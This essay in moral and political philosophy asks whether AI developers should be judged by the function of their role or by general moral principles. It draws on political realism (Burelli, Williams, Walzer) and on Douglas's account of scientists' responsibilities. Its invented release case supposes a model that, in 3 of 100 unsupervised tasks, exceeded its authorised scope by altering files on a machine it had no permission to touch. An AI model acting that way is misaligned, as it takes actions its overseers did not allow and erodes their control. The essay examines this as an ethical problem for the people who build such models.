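# Should AI developers be judged by the standards of their role or by general moral principles?

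## The question and the terms it uses

Some jobs permit people to do things that would be wrong for anyone else, or give them duties that nobody else has. Judges send people to prison, soldiers kill, and defence lawyers argue for clients they believe are guilty. AI developers, the people and companies that build AI models, also make decisions that affect many strangers, and there is no agreement on how to judge them. One answer comes from political realism, a school of political theory whose members judge political conduct by what politics has to accomplish rather than by the morality of private life. If ministers should be judged this way, perhaps developers should be too. The rival answer is that ordinary moral principles apply fully to developers, as they do to everyone else.

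### The release case

An invented example, the release case, makes the disagreement concrete. A company has finished a new model that works through long tasks without supervision. In the final tests the model went beyond its authorised scope in 3 of 100 such tasks: it took some step that its instructions did not allow, such as altering files on a machine it had no permission to touch. A rival expects to release a comparable model in six weeks. A defence ministry wants access. Company policy permits release. One engineer on the project thinks that release would be wrong. (Release means making the model available outside the company, whether in full or to selected users, so handing it to the ministry alone would count.)

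With 3 failures in 100 trials, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 0.6 to about 8.5 per cent, and the count doesn't measure how bad a failure could be. But more testing would not necessarily end the argument. The engineer and the chief executive might agree about the rate, the likely damage and the rival's plans, and still disagree about release because they disagree about what a company in this position ought to do.

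Suppose the company goes ahead with the release. Asking whether the people involved acted well can mean asking whether they performed their roles well. Did the engineer test carefully and report all three failures, did the head of safety apply the policy correctly, and did the chief executive reach a decision that the board could defend? It can also mean asking whether they did right by the people whom the model may harm. These questions can have different answers. A head of safety who applies a lax policy to the letter, knowing that it is lax, may do her job well and still do wrong. A chief executive who cancels the release for reasons of conscience and loses the company its largest customers may be admirable as a person but, at least to the shareholders, poor at the job.

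Not everyone separates the two readings. *Political normativity and the functional autonomy of politics* (Burelli, 2022) has an epigraph from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who considers a government too weak to govern immoral in the same sense as a corrupt judge, a cowardly soldier or an ignorant teacher. On that usage, failing at the role is a kind of immorality. But ignorance and cruelty in a teacher are different faults, and calling both immoral makes it hard to ask which matters more.

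The three people in the case also hold different roles. The head of safety can refuse to approve the release, if the company has given her that power. The engineer's approval isn't required, but she can object, decline to work on the launch, or resign. The chief executive can overrule them both and then has to answer to the board. Publishing the test results might be a proper use of the chief executive's authority, but a breach of contract if the engineer did it.

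### Roles, functions and obligations

A role is a social position, such as judge, engineer or minister, that carries its own duties and permissions. A judge's role, for example, permits imprisoning someone for ten years, which would be kidnapping if a private citizen did it. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins describes roles within an organisation as jobs or tasks connected by lines of reporting and delegation. She counts informal expectations among a role's demands, including norms of ambition or cost-cutting that may not appear in any job description. An expectation that engineers will not delay a launch could be a demand of this kind.

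Collins also explains why a conscientious employee might go along with a decision she dislikes. In a large organisation with divided labour, nobody knows what everybody else is doing, so it is often reasonable to trust the system, provided there is some independent reason to think it is morally in order. The engineer may not know what monitoring the head of safety has planned or what terms are on offer to the ministry. She no longer has a basis for trust if she learns that colleagues are not doing their part, or comes to doubt the company as a whole. Collins's example is the scandal in Australia's largest banks, where staff forged customers' signatures and charged fees to dead customers. She adds that individually harmless decisions can combine to make an organisation place bad demands on its members. In the release case, then, a verdict on the company does not follow from verdicts on its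 staff, or the other way round.

The function of a role or institution is what it is for, or what explains why it exists and persists. These are often the same, as with a fire brigade, but they can differ. A company's founders may say that its safety team is there to stop dangerous releases, while the team persists because customers and regulators like to see one.

A functional standard is a measure of how well a person or institution performs its function. By this standard, a good judge decides cases competently and according to law, and a judge who takes bribes fails whatever her other merits. Burelli derives his functional standard for political institutions from the way biologists explain organs. He gives the examples of a heart that pumps blood well and an army that exerts military force effectively.

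In *The Pure Normativity of Realism*, the political theorist Carlo Burelli describes a good soldier as someone who is good at fighting, whether or not he is a good man. This is partly because the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes, much as the meaning of "small" does when we call an elephant small, though it is still a large animal. "Soldier" names a role with a function, so an officer choosing recruits knows roughly what to look for, such as courage, discipline and skill with weapons. A man may have all of these and be cruel to his family. It is harder to say what would make him good as a man, since it is not obvious that human beings have a function. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Hume, G. E. Moore, R. M. Hare and others believed that nobody can give a functional account of a human being as one can of a watch, which is good if it keeps telling the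 correct time.

Burelli adds that if being a good man requires abstaining from violence, then nobody can be both a good man and a good soldier, much as Machiavelli thought that a good Christian could not be a good politician. But the existence of two standards, even ones that sometimes conflict, does not show that the functional one should take priority. Burelli believes that the function of politics takes priority over other moral considerations, without excluding them. He needs a separate argument for that, based on what social groups must have to survive.

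Aristotle raised an early version of this question in *Politics* when he asked whether a good man and a good citizen have the same virtue. He compared citizens to a ship's crew, in which the rower, the pilot and the lookout each have their own virtue. He then asked whether the virtues of the good man and the good citizen are ever united in one person, and considered the excellent magistrate. The engineer, the head of safety and the chief executive at an AI company are a crew in this sense, and it would be a mistake to judge one of them by the standards of another's role.

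A role obligation is a duty a person has because of her role. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her client's confession secret, while a neighbour who overhears it has no such duty. Philosophers disagree about what makes these duties binding. According to a summary on the directory PhilPeople, Michael Hardimon's 1994 article "Role Obligations" defines them as moral requirements attached to institutional roles. *All Together Now* defends the claim that merely occupying a socially recognised role creates moral duties, though other considerations can defeat them. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* argues that identifying with a role gives a person a strong reason to do what it requires. If the engineer took her job for the salary and has never identified with it, identification gives her no reason to help with the launch, but on the view in *All Together Now*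 she has some duty to do her job simply because she holds it.

General moral principles bind people whatever role they hold. A judge who drives drunk does wrong just as any other driver would. The most relevant principle in the release case is that one should not harm others recklessly. It is hard to say whether a 3 per cent failure rate, a rival six weeks behind and a policy that permits release affect what counts as reckless. Writers who contrast general principles with the morality of office sometimes call them "private morality", which can mislead because the principles apply at work as well as at home.

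### Political realism and moralism

Moralism is the realists' name for the view that political conduct and institutions should conform to prior moral principles. The current debate goes back to an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published posthumously in 2005. According to Jubb (2022), in *Political Realism*, Williams thought that moralists treat the moral as prior to the political and so turn political philosophy into applied morality. Rossi and Sleat (2014), in *Realism in Normative Political Theory*, set out the two forms of moralism he described. In the "enactment model", a theorist starts from an ideal such as happiness or equality and works out what politics should do to bring it about. In the "structural model", the theorist starts from something like a list of moral rights and works out what nobody may do in politics, however useful it might be. In the release case,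 a company following the enactment model would ask which decision does most for human welfare, while one following the structural model would ask whether release violates anyone's rights.

Political realism is the view that politics has its own standards and is not applied ethics. Jubb, following the political theorist Alison McQueen, lists four commitments that realists share: politics is a distinctive activity; conflict is part of it and will not resolve itself; order is fragile and valuable; and a theory that ignores these facts is a bad guide to action. Realists disagree about how much room this leaves for morality. On the strong version that Rossi and Sleat describe, political values can guide politics without moral ones. On the weak version, morality may be one source of political standards, but politics does not reduce to it. In *Realism and Political Normativity*, Sleat (2022) argues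 that only a minority of realists hold the strong version and that critics have mistaken it for the whole school. Realists also need not believe that might is right. In *Legitimacy in Realist Thought*, Sleat (2014) places realism between moralism and Realpolitik, and relies on what Williams called the "basic legitimation demand": a state must offer each of its subjects a justification of its power, and a state that can only force them to obey dominates them rather than ruling politically.

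Two other doctrines are also called realism. Realism in international relations views world politics as a competition among states that pursue their own security and interests (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Realism in International Relations*). It shares ancestors with political realism, including Machiavelli and Hobbes, but it concerns relations between states, while the realism of Williams and his successors concerns the standards for judging political life in general. Moral realism belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. A moral realist can be either a political realist or a moralist, because the existence of moral facts does not settle how they bear on politics.

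Political realists write mainly about states and the people who govern them, so anyone who wants to judge AI developers in the realist way has to show that companies and engineers are enough like states and ministers for the comparison to hold. Some political theorists doubt that even ministers should be judged this way. Baderin's *The Continuity of Ethics and Political Theory*, for example, rejects the realist call for a firmer boundary between moral and political thought.

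### Three positions and where they part

The functional view extends political realism to AI developers. On this view, one should judge a developer first by how well it performs the function of its role, and give other moral considerations their full weight only once that function is secure. On the general-morality view, the principles that bind everyone also bind developers, and a role can add to a person's duties but cannot by itself excuse reckless harm. This view draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between scientists' role responsibilities and their general responsibilities. On the justified-role view, moral reasons determine whether a role should exist and what its rules should be, and the role then guides its holder's conduct.

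The choice between the three views hardly matters in easy cases. If the engineer had hidden the three failures, supporters of each view would condemn her, whether for bad testing, for deceit, or for breaking a rule that any defensible version of her role would include.

One reason the release case is harder is that it is unclear whether AI developers have a settled role. Judges have statutes, training and courts of appeal, and most people know what a judge is for. The company's purpose might be to sell useful products, make a dangerous technology safer, strengthen its country or reward its investors, and these purposes favour different decisions about the ministry's request. Without a settled function, the functional view has no standard for judging developers, and the justified-role view has no role that could guide them. This problem affects the general-morality view less, though its holders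 still have to say what counts as recklessness in a field with few established standards of care.

If people dispute what an AI developer's role is, somebody has to define it. That could be the company, its engineers as a profession, the ministry as a customer, the legislature or the courts. A company that defines its own role also sets the standards it is judged by. A ministry that defines the role might consider only the uses it wants for itself.

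Even if everyone agrees that the company exists to supply useful and reliable models, that might not settle the decision. Three failures in a hundred would count against the model, but the company's function alone does not determine how many failures are too many, or whether the rival's six weeks matter. The same doubt arises about oversight, the checks on a developer's conduct by evaluators, auditors, regulators, boards or employees who report concerns. If the engineer's role is to build what the company has decided to build, she steps outside it and acts on conscience alone when she takes her worry to the board or a regulator. Collins thinks this is often wrong. When an organisation's demands on an employee appear to conflict with morality, more fundamental demands of the same role may oblige the employee to challenge them, sometimes from within and sometimes by whistleblowing, in which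 case the engineer who objects to the release would be doing her job.

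## The realist case for judging conduct by function

Present-day realists mostly ask where the standards of politics come from. The older writers they draw on usually began with a ruler or minister who had to do something bad, and asked what to think of him. Supporters of the functional view, who hold that people in certain roles should be judged first by the function of their role, have to answer both questions. They have to explain why that standard binds anyone, and what happens to ordinary morality when the standard overrides it.

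### Rulers and dirty hands

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* after he lost his post in the Florentine government in 1512. He argued that a ruler who insists on acting well in everything, among so many who don't, will come to ruin. A ruler must therefore learn how not to be good, but act on it only when necessary. Burelli and Destri (2021), in *The Sources of Political Normativity*, point out that everybody already knew Renaissance princes behaved immorally, and that the scandal was the claim that they were justified. The advice to use cunning and force would serve a benevolent prince as well as a malevolent one, and Machiavelli asks neither to feel regret. On a reading that Isaiah Berlin made famous, he had exchanged Christian morality for the virtues of pagan Rome, and a prince who lived by those virtues would have little to regret.

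The German sociologist Max Weber gave the problem its modern form in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation". Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what principle requires and leaves the outcome to God or to other people's consciences, while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable consequences of his actions. In the release case, a chief executive acts on conviction if he withholds the model on principle without considering what the rival will release in six weeks. Weber thought conviction alone was dangerous in politics because the politician's means include violence, but he didn't think calculating consequences was enough either. He admired the person who takes consequences seriously and still reaches a point where he can go no further, and he warned that anyone who takes up political power puts his soul at risk. Burelli and Destri read the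 ethic of responsibility as a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. If they are right, Weber was arguing about which morality suits politics, and a moralist could agree with him.

In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer imagines a leader whose forces have captured a rebel who knows, or probably knows, the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings across the city and set to go off within a day. The leader orders the rebel tortured, although he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but still commits a moral crime by doing so. His guilt is a sign that he still accepts the rule he broke and won't treat breaking it as ordinary policy. Walzer finds Weber's account of this guilt too private, since the politician alone judges his own suffering. He prefers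 the killers in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution as punishment for what they have done, though politicians rarely face any comparable punishment.

Bernard Williams's "Politics and Moral Character" appeared in 1978 in the same volume as Thomas Nagel's essay on public morality. Williams agrees that a politician who is justified in betraying someone can still wrong that person, who can fairly complain. He also values regret for a practical reason. Politicians who are reluctant to do ugly things when necessary are the most likely to refrain when it isn't necessary. Someone who judged ministers purely by results could accept this, because it treats reluctance as a trait that makes them better at their job. Walzer's guilty leader is harder to fit into a functional standard. He is guilty only if the moral rule still bound him when he broke it, so anyone who cites Walzer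 to support a separate standard for office has to accept that morality also applies to officeholders.

Mark Philp's *Political Conduct* (2007) comes closest to a functional standard for individuals. As quoted by Sleat, Philp holds that judging political conduct requires identifying the standards "intrinsic and internal" to politics and the conditions under which those standards have or lack ethical weight. A party manager who excels at buying votes with favours may meet an internal standard, but whether he deserves credit for it is a separate question. Philp's formula allows for regret but does not require it.

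### The basic legitimation demand

In his later essays Williams turned from politicians to states. He held that the "first political question" is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people cannot take up any other political question until they have some answer to it. Securing these things already sounds like a function of the state. But Williams did not accept just any order, because a state that terrorises some of its subjects leaves them with the problem that politics should have solved. He therefore held that a state must also meet the basic legitimation demand, which requires it to justify its power to each of its subjects.

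Legitimacy comes in degrees, and a state can meet the demand without satisfying everybody. But Williams added a "critical theory principle", which discounts any acceptance that the state's own coercion has produced. If a ruler's secret police have frightened people into believing in him, their belief does not make him more legitimate. Williams did not much mind whether the demand is a moral principle. If it is one, he wrote, "it does not represent a morality which is prior to politics". He thought politics exists to replace the situation in which one group terrorises another, so the demand arises wherever there is politics.

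The demand therefore limits how a state may keep order. A dictatorship that decides quickly and enforces its decisions everywhere might do very well on a test of effectiveness without meeting the demand.

### Is there a distinctively political normativity?

Philosophers use "normativity" to mean whatever makes an "ought" binding. They commonly distinguish moral normativity from other kinds, such as prudential normativity, which concerns a person's own interests, and epistemic normativity, which concerns what to believe given the evidence. Some realists would add political normativity as another kind. In *Is There a Distinctively Political Normativity?*, Leader Maynard and Worsnip (2018) reconstruct five arguments for adding it and reject them all, though they accept much else in realism.

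Whether political normativity is moral depends largely on where one draws the boundary of morality. It is trivially moral if morality covers every consideration about what to do, and trivially nonmoral if morality covers only dealings between private individuals. Leader Maynard and Worsnip point out that doctors may do things that other people may not, yet medical ethics still counts as ethics. A principle that applies only in politics can likewise be a moral principle. They add that few moralists regard politics as private morality on a larger scale. Jubb (2019), in *On What a Distinctively Political Normativity Is*, disagrees. G. A. Cohen, for example, argued that socialism is the best way to run a society because it is the best way to run a camping trip, and some just war theorists treat the limits on killing in war as continuous with those on individual self-defence.

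Morality can itself limit the enforcement of moral duties. A man can have a moral duty to visit his sick mother while everyone else has a moral duty not to force him to go. This counts against one argument for a separate political normativity, which is that a state may have no business enforcing a true moral principle, so legitimacy seems to depend on something besides morality. Jubb does not defend this argument. He thinks realists are unlikely to have made it, because they are well aware that morality can limit enforcement.

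Realists have a better argument, which is that people need politics because they disagree about morality, so morality cannot settle what they should do together. Leader Maynard and Worsnip reply that "settle" is ambiguous. An election settles a dispute in practice, whereas a moral principle settles it only by identifying who is right, whether or not anybody listens, and moralists claim no more than that. Jubb answers that a correct evaluation can be useless. One could value every book in the British Library at its resale price, but the figures would give nobody a conclusive reason to do anything, because part of the point of the books is that they form a collection. In his political example, a government that tried to equalise happiness would have to send officials to ask people how happy they were. Many would resent the question, and a theory that ignores their resentment is a poor guide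 for the government. This is a good objection to such theories, but it does not show that the standards of politics are nonmoral, since a moralist can count the resentment among the facts that bear on what is right.

Realists also say that political standards depend on the practices and attitudes of particular societies. If moral standards did not depend on these, the two would differ in kind. Leader Maynard and Worsnip doubt that many realists can argue this way, because the obvious alternative to morality depending on societies is that it is objective, and realists tend to be sceptical of that. Jubb suggests that people may construct both kinds of standard in different ways, much as the norms for forming beliefs may differ in structure from the norms for treating one another. This shows only that a difference could exist, and a realist would still have to describe it.

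Philp's work supplies an argument from the content of political norms. In a 2010 article he describes politics as systematically more consequentialist than private morality. Political virtue may require lying, and it does not include modesty or generosity. Leader Maynard and Worsnip think a single moral principle, that people should not lie unless it is necessary to avoid disaster, could explain the difference over lying. Politicians face possible disasters more often than other people do, so the principle permits them to lie more often. They also borrow a test from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who ties moral judgement to blame and resentment. On this test, people who would blame a minister for telling a truth that set off a massacre are judging that she had a moral duty to lie. Jubb objects that Leader Maynard and Worsnip never commit themselves to Darwall's test, so it is unclear what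 would count as winning the argument. He also compares politics with science, where norms about evidence and publication may derive from general norms of belief but are still useful to treat as a separate field. Leader Maynard and Worsnip could accept nearly all of that, because they never denied that politics has principles of its own, so the disagreement on this point is mainly about a label.

The dispute over the basic legitimation demand is substantive. Leader Maynard and Worsnip first object to Williams's definition of politics, on which political terror would not be political and war rarely would be. They then argue that no definition could give a ruler a reason to meet the demand. Employment, unlike forced labour, requires consent by definition, but that gives a slave-owner no reason to start employing people. In the same way, if politics by definition meets the legitimation demand,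 a ruler can still ask why he should practise politics rather than domination. Jubb, following Edward Hall, replies that for Williams politics requires only that the demand arise, not that the state satisfy it. He adds that the wish to trace every political principle to something deeper is a kind of foundationalism that needs its own defence. His first reply improves the definition but weakens the realist argument, because if a regime can be political and fail the demand, the nature of politics does not explain what is wrong with failing it.

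Sleat would rather drop the search for a nonmoral source of political norms. He thinks those norms can be distinctively political and still share a good deal with morality, just as an opera can be distinctively Wagnerian and have a good deal in common with one by Verdi. Williams thought the only practical question was what to do all things considered, and that moral considerations were one kind among those that bear on it. He objected that moralists treat liberal values as the foundation of the liberal state, when the same history produced both. On this milder view, moral norms reach politics "filtered" through the realities of political life. An event abstract published by the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) calls the view "underdeveloped and vague". The criticism is partly fair, because until someone explains how the filter works, two ministers could apply it to the same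 principle and arrive at opposite policies.

Enzo Rossi, who has also answered the critics with Adrian Kreutz, does want a nonmoral source. Radical realists like Rossi examine the stories that justify a group's power and check them against evidence about how that power works. Burelli and Destri consider this a legitimate but limited use of epistemic norms. If evidence shows that politics is nothing like a camping trip, people should stop believing that it is, but the evidence alone does not determine what they should do.

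Jubb would rather judge realism by its concrete work. His example is Judith Shklar's *Ordinary Vices* (1984), which ranks cruelty first among the everyday vices and treats hypocrisy comparatively leniently, because campaigns to make people virtuous tend to end in repression. This is a promising way to assess people in office, since it starts from how power affects those who hold it and those who live under it, but putting cruelty first looks like a moral judgement.

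Leader Maynard and Worsnip worry more about how the classification is used than about the classification itself. The American diplomat George Kennan wrote that the needs a government serves, such as military security, "have no moral quality", and that a government acting on them need not accept moral reproach. If politics has its own normativity, separate from morality, any government could give its critics this answer.

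### Burelli's argument from functions

In *The Problem of Political Normativity Understood as Functional Normativity*, Erman and Möller (2023) describe Burelli's functional account as an attempt to keep a nonmoral standard for politics while avoiding the criticisms that earlier attempts faced.

Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, takes his theory of functions from the philosopher Larry Wright. On this theory, X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts today, because it helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Philosophers call such functions etiological because they depend on a thing's causal history. A heart can have this function even if nobody designed it and it won't help to produce more hearts. For example, a mule's heart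 has the function of pumping blood, although mules are sterile.

Functional explanations are harder to defend for institutions. Critics such as Jon Elster accepted them in biology but doubted them in the social sciences, where nobody had offered a mechanism comparable to natural selection. Burelli replies that human practices can also undergo selection, because they vary and only some last. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he suggests that a function explains why an institution withstands shocks, but need not explain how it began. This makes the theory usable, but people can still dispute which function an institution has. Someone who thinks states lasted because they let a few people tax the rest will assign them a different function from someone who thinks they lasted because they settled quarrels. Burelli concedes that in social cases it is harder to distinguish an institution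 that fails at its function from one that never had it.

He needs that distinction because a standard is something a thing can fail to meet. The eyes of an animal that has gone blind still have the function of seeing, so they are bad eyes. The vestigial eyes of a species that has lived in dark caves for many generations no longer have that function, so they aren't bad at anything. Similarly, a parliament that hasn't managed to pass a budget in years is a bad parliament, because it still has the function of passing one.

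Judging something by its function doesn't involve morality. A knife is good if it cuts well. In Burelli's example, Hitler's heart was a good heart if it pumped his blood well, even though people had reasons to wish it had been a bad one.

Members of a social group need some decisions that bind all of them, but they keep disagreeing about what those decisions should be. Burelli and Destri add that, without a central authority, at least some would use violence to get their way. The function of politics is to make binding collective decisions in these conditions. In *A genealogy of politics*, Burelli and Prinz (2024) separate this need from the mechanisms that meet it. Just as societies produce and distribute food in different ways, monarchies, aristocracies and democracies reach binding decisions in different ways. Voters who are disgusted with politicians may have good reason to look for a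 better mechanism, but they would still need some way to make binding decisions.

Burelli concludes that one should judge political institutions by their capacity to select and implement collective decisions. A legislature whose laws nobody enforces fails this test, and so does a government that has an obedient police force but no way to reach decisions. This standard for institutions doesn't translate simply into one for the people who work in them. For example, a minister who resigns in protest may weaken the government for a month but improve its decisions for years.

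The last step in the argument is the claim that justice, fairness, freedom and equality count only once the function is secure, because a group that cannot make binding decisions cannot preserve itself or its members. Burelli calls this capacity "the first virtue of political institutions", echoing John Rawls's description of justice. How much this priority permits depends on what "secure" means. A government on the edge of civil war might have grounds to postpone an election, but one in firm control does not, though such governments often claim to face an emergency.

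The theory of functions also can't establish the priority claim on its own, as two of Burelli's examples show. He imagines a polar bear born with extra glands that shed heat. In the Arctic the glands would kill it. At the equator they would help, but shedding heat would not be their function until later generations had inherited them because they helped. He also imagines a planet with strange gravity, where pumping blood damages the body but is still the heart's function. So whether an effect is beneficial is a separate question from whether it is a function. Binding decisions are urgent because people may die without them, and they would be just as urgent if politics had no etiological function.

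### Torturers, assassins and soldiers

A torturer who reliably makes prisoners talk performs a function well, but hardly anyone thinks this counts in favour of what he does. Functional success seems a poor standard for judging conduct because it is compatible with atrocity.

Burelli discusses a similar case, an assassin who is good at killing on demand. He accepts that the assassin is functionally good, but says the conflict with morality is easy to resolve because there should not be assassins. Soldiers are different, because many people believe a state cannot survive among rival states without them. So the functional standard applies to both, but people have reason to want only soldiers to meet it.

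That answer works for assassins but has trouble with the torturer. A government that believes it needs torture will class him with the soldiers, as Walzer's leader did for one night. The government may be wrong, since whether torture is ever necessary is partly an empirical question. But suppose its capacity to govern does depend on torture. Burelli lets other moral considerations count once the basic function is secure, which would be too late for the prisoner. Williams's legitimation demand does better, because it already applies to how a state secures order. A defender of the functional view could add a similar limit, but he would then need to explain, without appealing to the function itself, why the limit holds even when it makes the function harder to perform.

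A related objection is that Burelli's argument is moral throughout. It holds that people accept the standard for soldiers and reject the one for assassins because soldiering is morally warranted and assassination is not. Burelli replies that no function is good or bad in itself. Soldiers may fight in an unjust war and still be good soldiers, as he thinks many in the Wehrmacht were, and a skilled assassin might be useful if the target were Hitler. This shows that skill at a function is independent of morality, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about why anyone should care about the skill. Burelli's answer to that question varies with the moral context.

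Leader Maynard and Worsnip warned that if every field with its own principles counts as having its own kind of normativity, the number of kinds will be almost unlimited. Burelli answers that functional normativity is one kind with many instances, just as prudence is one kind even though what is prudent differs from person to person. This is fair as a classification, but it makes the standards for knives, judges and torturers instances of the same kind of normativity, so something other than functional normativity has to determine which of them should guide conduct.

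Erman and Möller press this point. They are less concerned with whether functional normativity is genuine than with whether it is the right kind for the job Burelli gives it, and they think it isn't. An example shows why one might agree. Suppose a country is choosing between two constitutions. Both would produce decisions that people obey, but one denies the vote to a minority. The functional standard gives no reason to prefer the more inclusive one, unless the exclusion would eventually make the country harder to govern. Even then, the harm to the minority would count only as a threat to effectiveness.

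Erman and Möller raise the same difficulty for Jeremy Waldron in *What is Distinctive of Political Normativity?* Waldron's account of politics is close to Burelli's. He holds that politics arises when people feel the need for a common course of action but disagree about what it should be, and he infers that majority voting is the only legitimate way to decide. Erman and Möller reply that this follows only if the idea of politics already includes a particular view of fairness and equal respect. But then most societies in history had no politics, and the theories of Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, which allow courts to strike down laws, are not about politics. If the idea leaves out fairness and equality, it is compatible with almost every political principle and cannot help us choose between them. Erman and Möller find it more promising to look for what is distinctive about political normativity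 in the role-specific demands that political principles make.

Burelli can accept the thin version of the standard. Burelli and Prinz already grant that a monarchy can perform the function of politics, and a defender of the view can say that Burelli only wanted a minimum. The standard then condemns governments that cannot govern but gives little help in choosing between working ones. It will settle few disputes about political conduct, since most of them arise in countries with working governments.

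### Whether a functional standard gives anyone a reason to act

Saying that someone is good at a job evaluates her, but it is different from saying what she ought to do. Leader Maynard and Worsnip give the example of a good craftsperson, whose skill one can admire without asking whether she should spend her time making things. Similarly, an engineer may be excellent at preparing models for release, but it does not follow that she should prepare a particular model. They add that political skill can serve any agenda. On their account, a person has reason to take the means to an end because she has reason to pursue the end, and if that reason is moral, so is the reason to take the means. For example, a minister who morally ought to keep order also morally ought to learn how to strike bargains.

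Burelli and Destri reply that not every reason to pursue an end is moral. Someone with a prudential reason to become a professor has a prudential reason to publish, and an activist who wants a local stadium has reason to learn how to get one built. Critics can grant this and still say that moral reasons override other reasons when they conflict, so that a candidate on her way to a job interview has to stop for a drowning child. Burelli and Destri therefore also appeal to a principle that applies whether or not someone has a reason to pursue the end. Rationality requires people to take what they believe are the necessary means to whatever they intend. Someone who intends to become a professor, believes that this requires publishing, and doesn't intend to publish is irrational, even if he wants the job out of vanity and would do better to give it up.

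Applied to politics, the principle yields a nonmoral argument for order. People's aims differ widely, but nearly all of them require peace, so nearly everyone has a reason to support institutions that can keep it. Burelli and Destri admit that coherence is a weak requirement, because a person can satisfy it by keeping a false belief, as when someone who dislikes power imagines that politics works without it. They add epistemic norms, which require her to give up the belief when the evidence is against it. She could also become coherent by giving up the aim, and evidence alone cannot prevent that. The principle also applies to the torturer. If he intends to make the prisoner talk and knows how, coherence requires him to intend the means, so coherence alone doesn't distinguish his case from the soldier's.

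The argument is strongest for order because almost everyone needs it, but even then it doesn't apply to everyone. A warlord may do better without a state, and a citizen may want order but leave the work of maintaining it to others. Leader Maynard and Worsnip consider whether a community's shared aims could bind such people. They answer that these aims bind an individual only if she has an obligation to take the community's ends into account, and that no rule about means and ends can establish that obligation. Some communities also share aims, such as mass violence, that nobody should help them achieve.

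A functional standard therefore gives a person a reason to act only if a further premise holds. One such premise is that her own aims depend on the function, in which case her reason lasts as long as those aims do. Another is that other people depend on the function and have a moral claim on her to perform it. The second premise applies even to the warlord and the free-riding citizen, but it concedes the moralist's point that the reason comes from morality. A realist who accepts it can still argue that people in government should usually put keeping order first, because so many lives depend on it. That argument is weaker for functions that fewer people need, which may include whatever function an AI company has.

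## The case for holding developers to general morality

Supporters of the general-morality view start with what developers morally owe other people. A landlord must not rent out a flat if he knows its wiring could start a fire, and they believe an engineer or company that builds AI models has the same kind of duty to the people the models may harm. The usual objection is that some work is too valuable or too specialised for those doing it to worry about the consequences as well. Philosophers have examined that objection in the case of scientists, lawyers and an executioner.

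### Reckless and negligent scientists

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Harvard, wrote in 1947 that scientific freedom was essential and that limits on a scientist's subject matter were unthinkable. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) describes this as the standard view of the previous half-century. Its supporters thought knowledge was so valuable to society that scientists should pursue it without having to consider its possible effects outside the laboratory.

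Douglas distinguishes the general responsibilities people have as moral agents from the role responsibilities they have because of the positions they take on. A new role usually adds duties without removing any, as when someone becomes a parent. But a few roles also remove duties. A defence lawyer, for example, has no duty to report a client's past crimes. Douglas thinks this exemption works only because the legal system has a rigid structure, which makes the lawyer her client's advocate and gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. Scientists could claim a similar exemption if someone else had the job of preventing the harm their work might do.

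The most relevant general duties here are not to be reckless and not to be negligent. Douglas, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, defines a reckless person as one who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person as one who doesn't know he is creating such a risk but should. Suppose a man sets fire to a dry field to clear the brush, and the fire spreads to his neighbour's land. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knew it could spread and didn't care. He is to blame in both cases, even though he never intended the damage.

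The company in the release case found three failures in its own tests, so releasing the model is reckless if the risk is unreasonable. A company that had skipped the tests would have been negligent. Ordinary people may not see much difference between the two. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer similarly whether it had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run any evaluations. However, the two scenarios also differed in how much agency the AI had, which could have affected the judgments.

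It is harder to say whether the risk is unreasonable. Douglas thinks a driver may speed through city streets to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not for fun. If the ministry needed the model to stop an attack already under way, the company might be like the driver with the injured passenger. A rival's plan to release in six weeks is more like another car speeding down the same road. Douglas admits that people argue about which risks are justified, particularly when those at risk have no say in the decision.

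Scientists also have duties that come with the role. They must report data honestly, share important results, answer valid criticism, review colleagues' work and train their successors. Few scientists dispute these duties, which serve the search for knowledge. Douglas gives two reasons why they do not replace general moral duties, contrary to what the standard view implies.

Douglas argues first that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify every harm. Controlled experiments on people might be the best, perhaps the only, way to learn everything that a chemical does to the body, but parents would not hand over their children for such tests. Her second argument is that outsiders often can't take over the job of judging the risks of research. Scientists make many important choices while they adjust a method or interpret data, and the published report may not show those choices. Before the first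 test of a plutonium bomb, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy human life. Hans Bethe determined that it could not happen. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. She also cites the Asilomar conference, which followed scientists' own concerns about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

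Scientists can therefore either carry the general duty themselves or hand it to overseers and lose much of their control over their work. A single review at the start, like an ethics board's review of research on human subjects, would not be enough, because studies rarely go exactly as planned. The overseers would have to follow a project throughout, with the authority to change it wherever the scientists make a choice. Douglas thinks this would destroy scientific autonomy and doubts that anyone could make it work, though she accepts that review boards and public discussion can share part of the burden. She expects the vast majority of research to continue, in some cases more slowly, and doesn't conclude that whole fields should be off limits.

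This choice fits an AI company better than it fits an engineer. A company that wants to decide for itself when its models are ready, without outsiders able to stop it, has to consider the risks that outsiders would otherwise consider. An engineer has already given up most of her autonomy to her employer. On Douglas's reasoning, that relieves her of the duty to consider those risks only if someone else at the company has taken it on and has the power to act on it. If the head of safety merely checks the release against a policy that the engineer knows is lax, nobody has taken over her duty.

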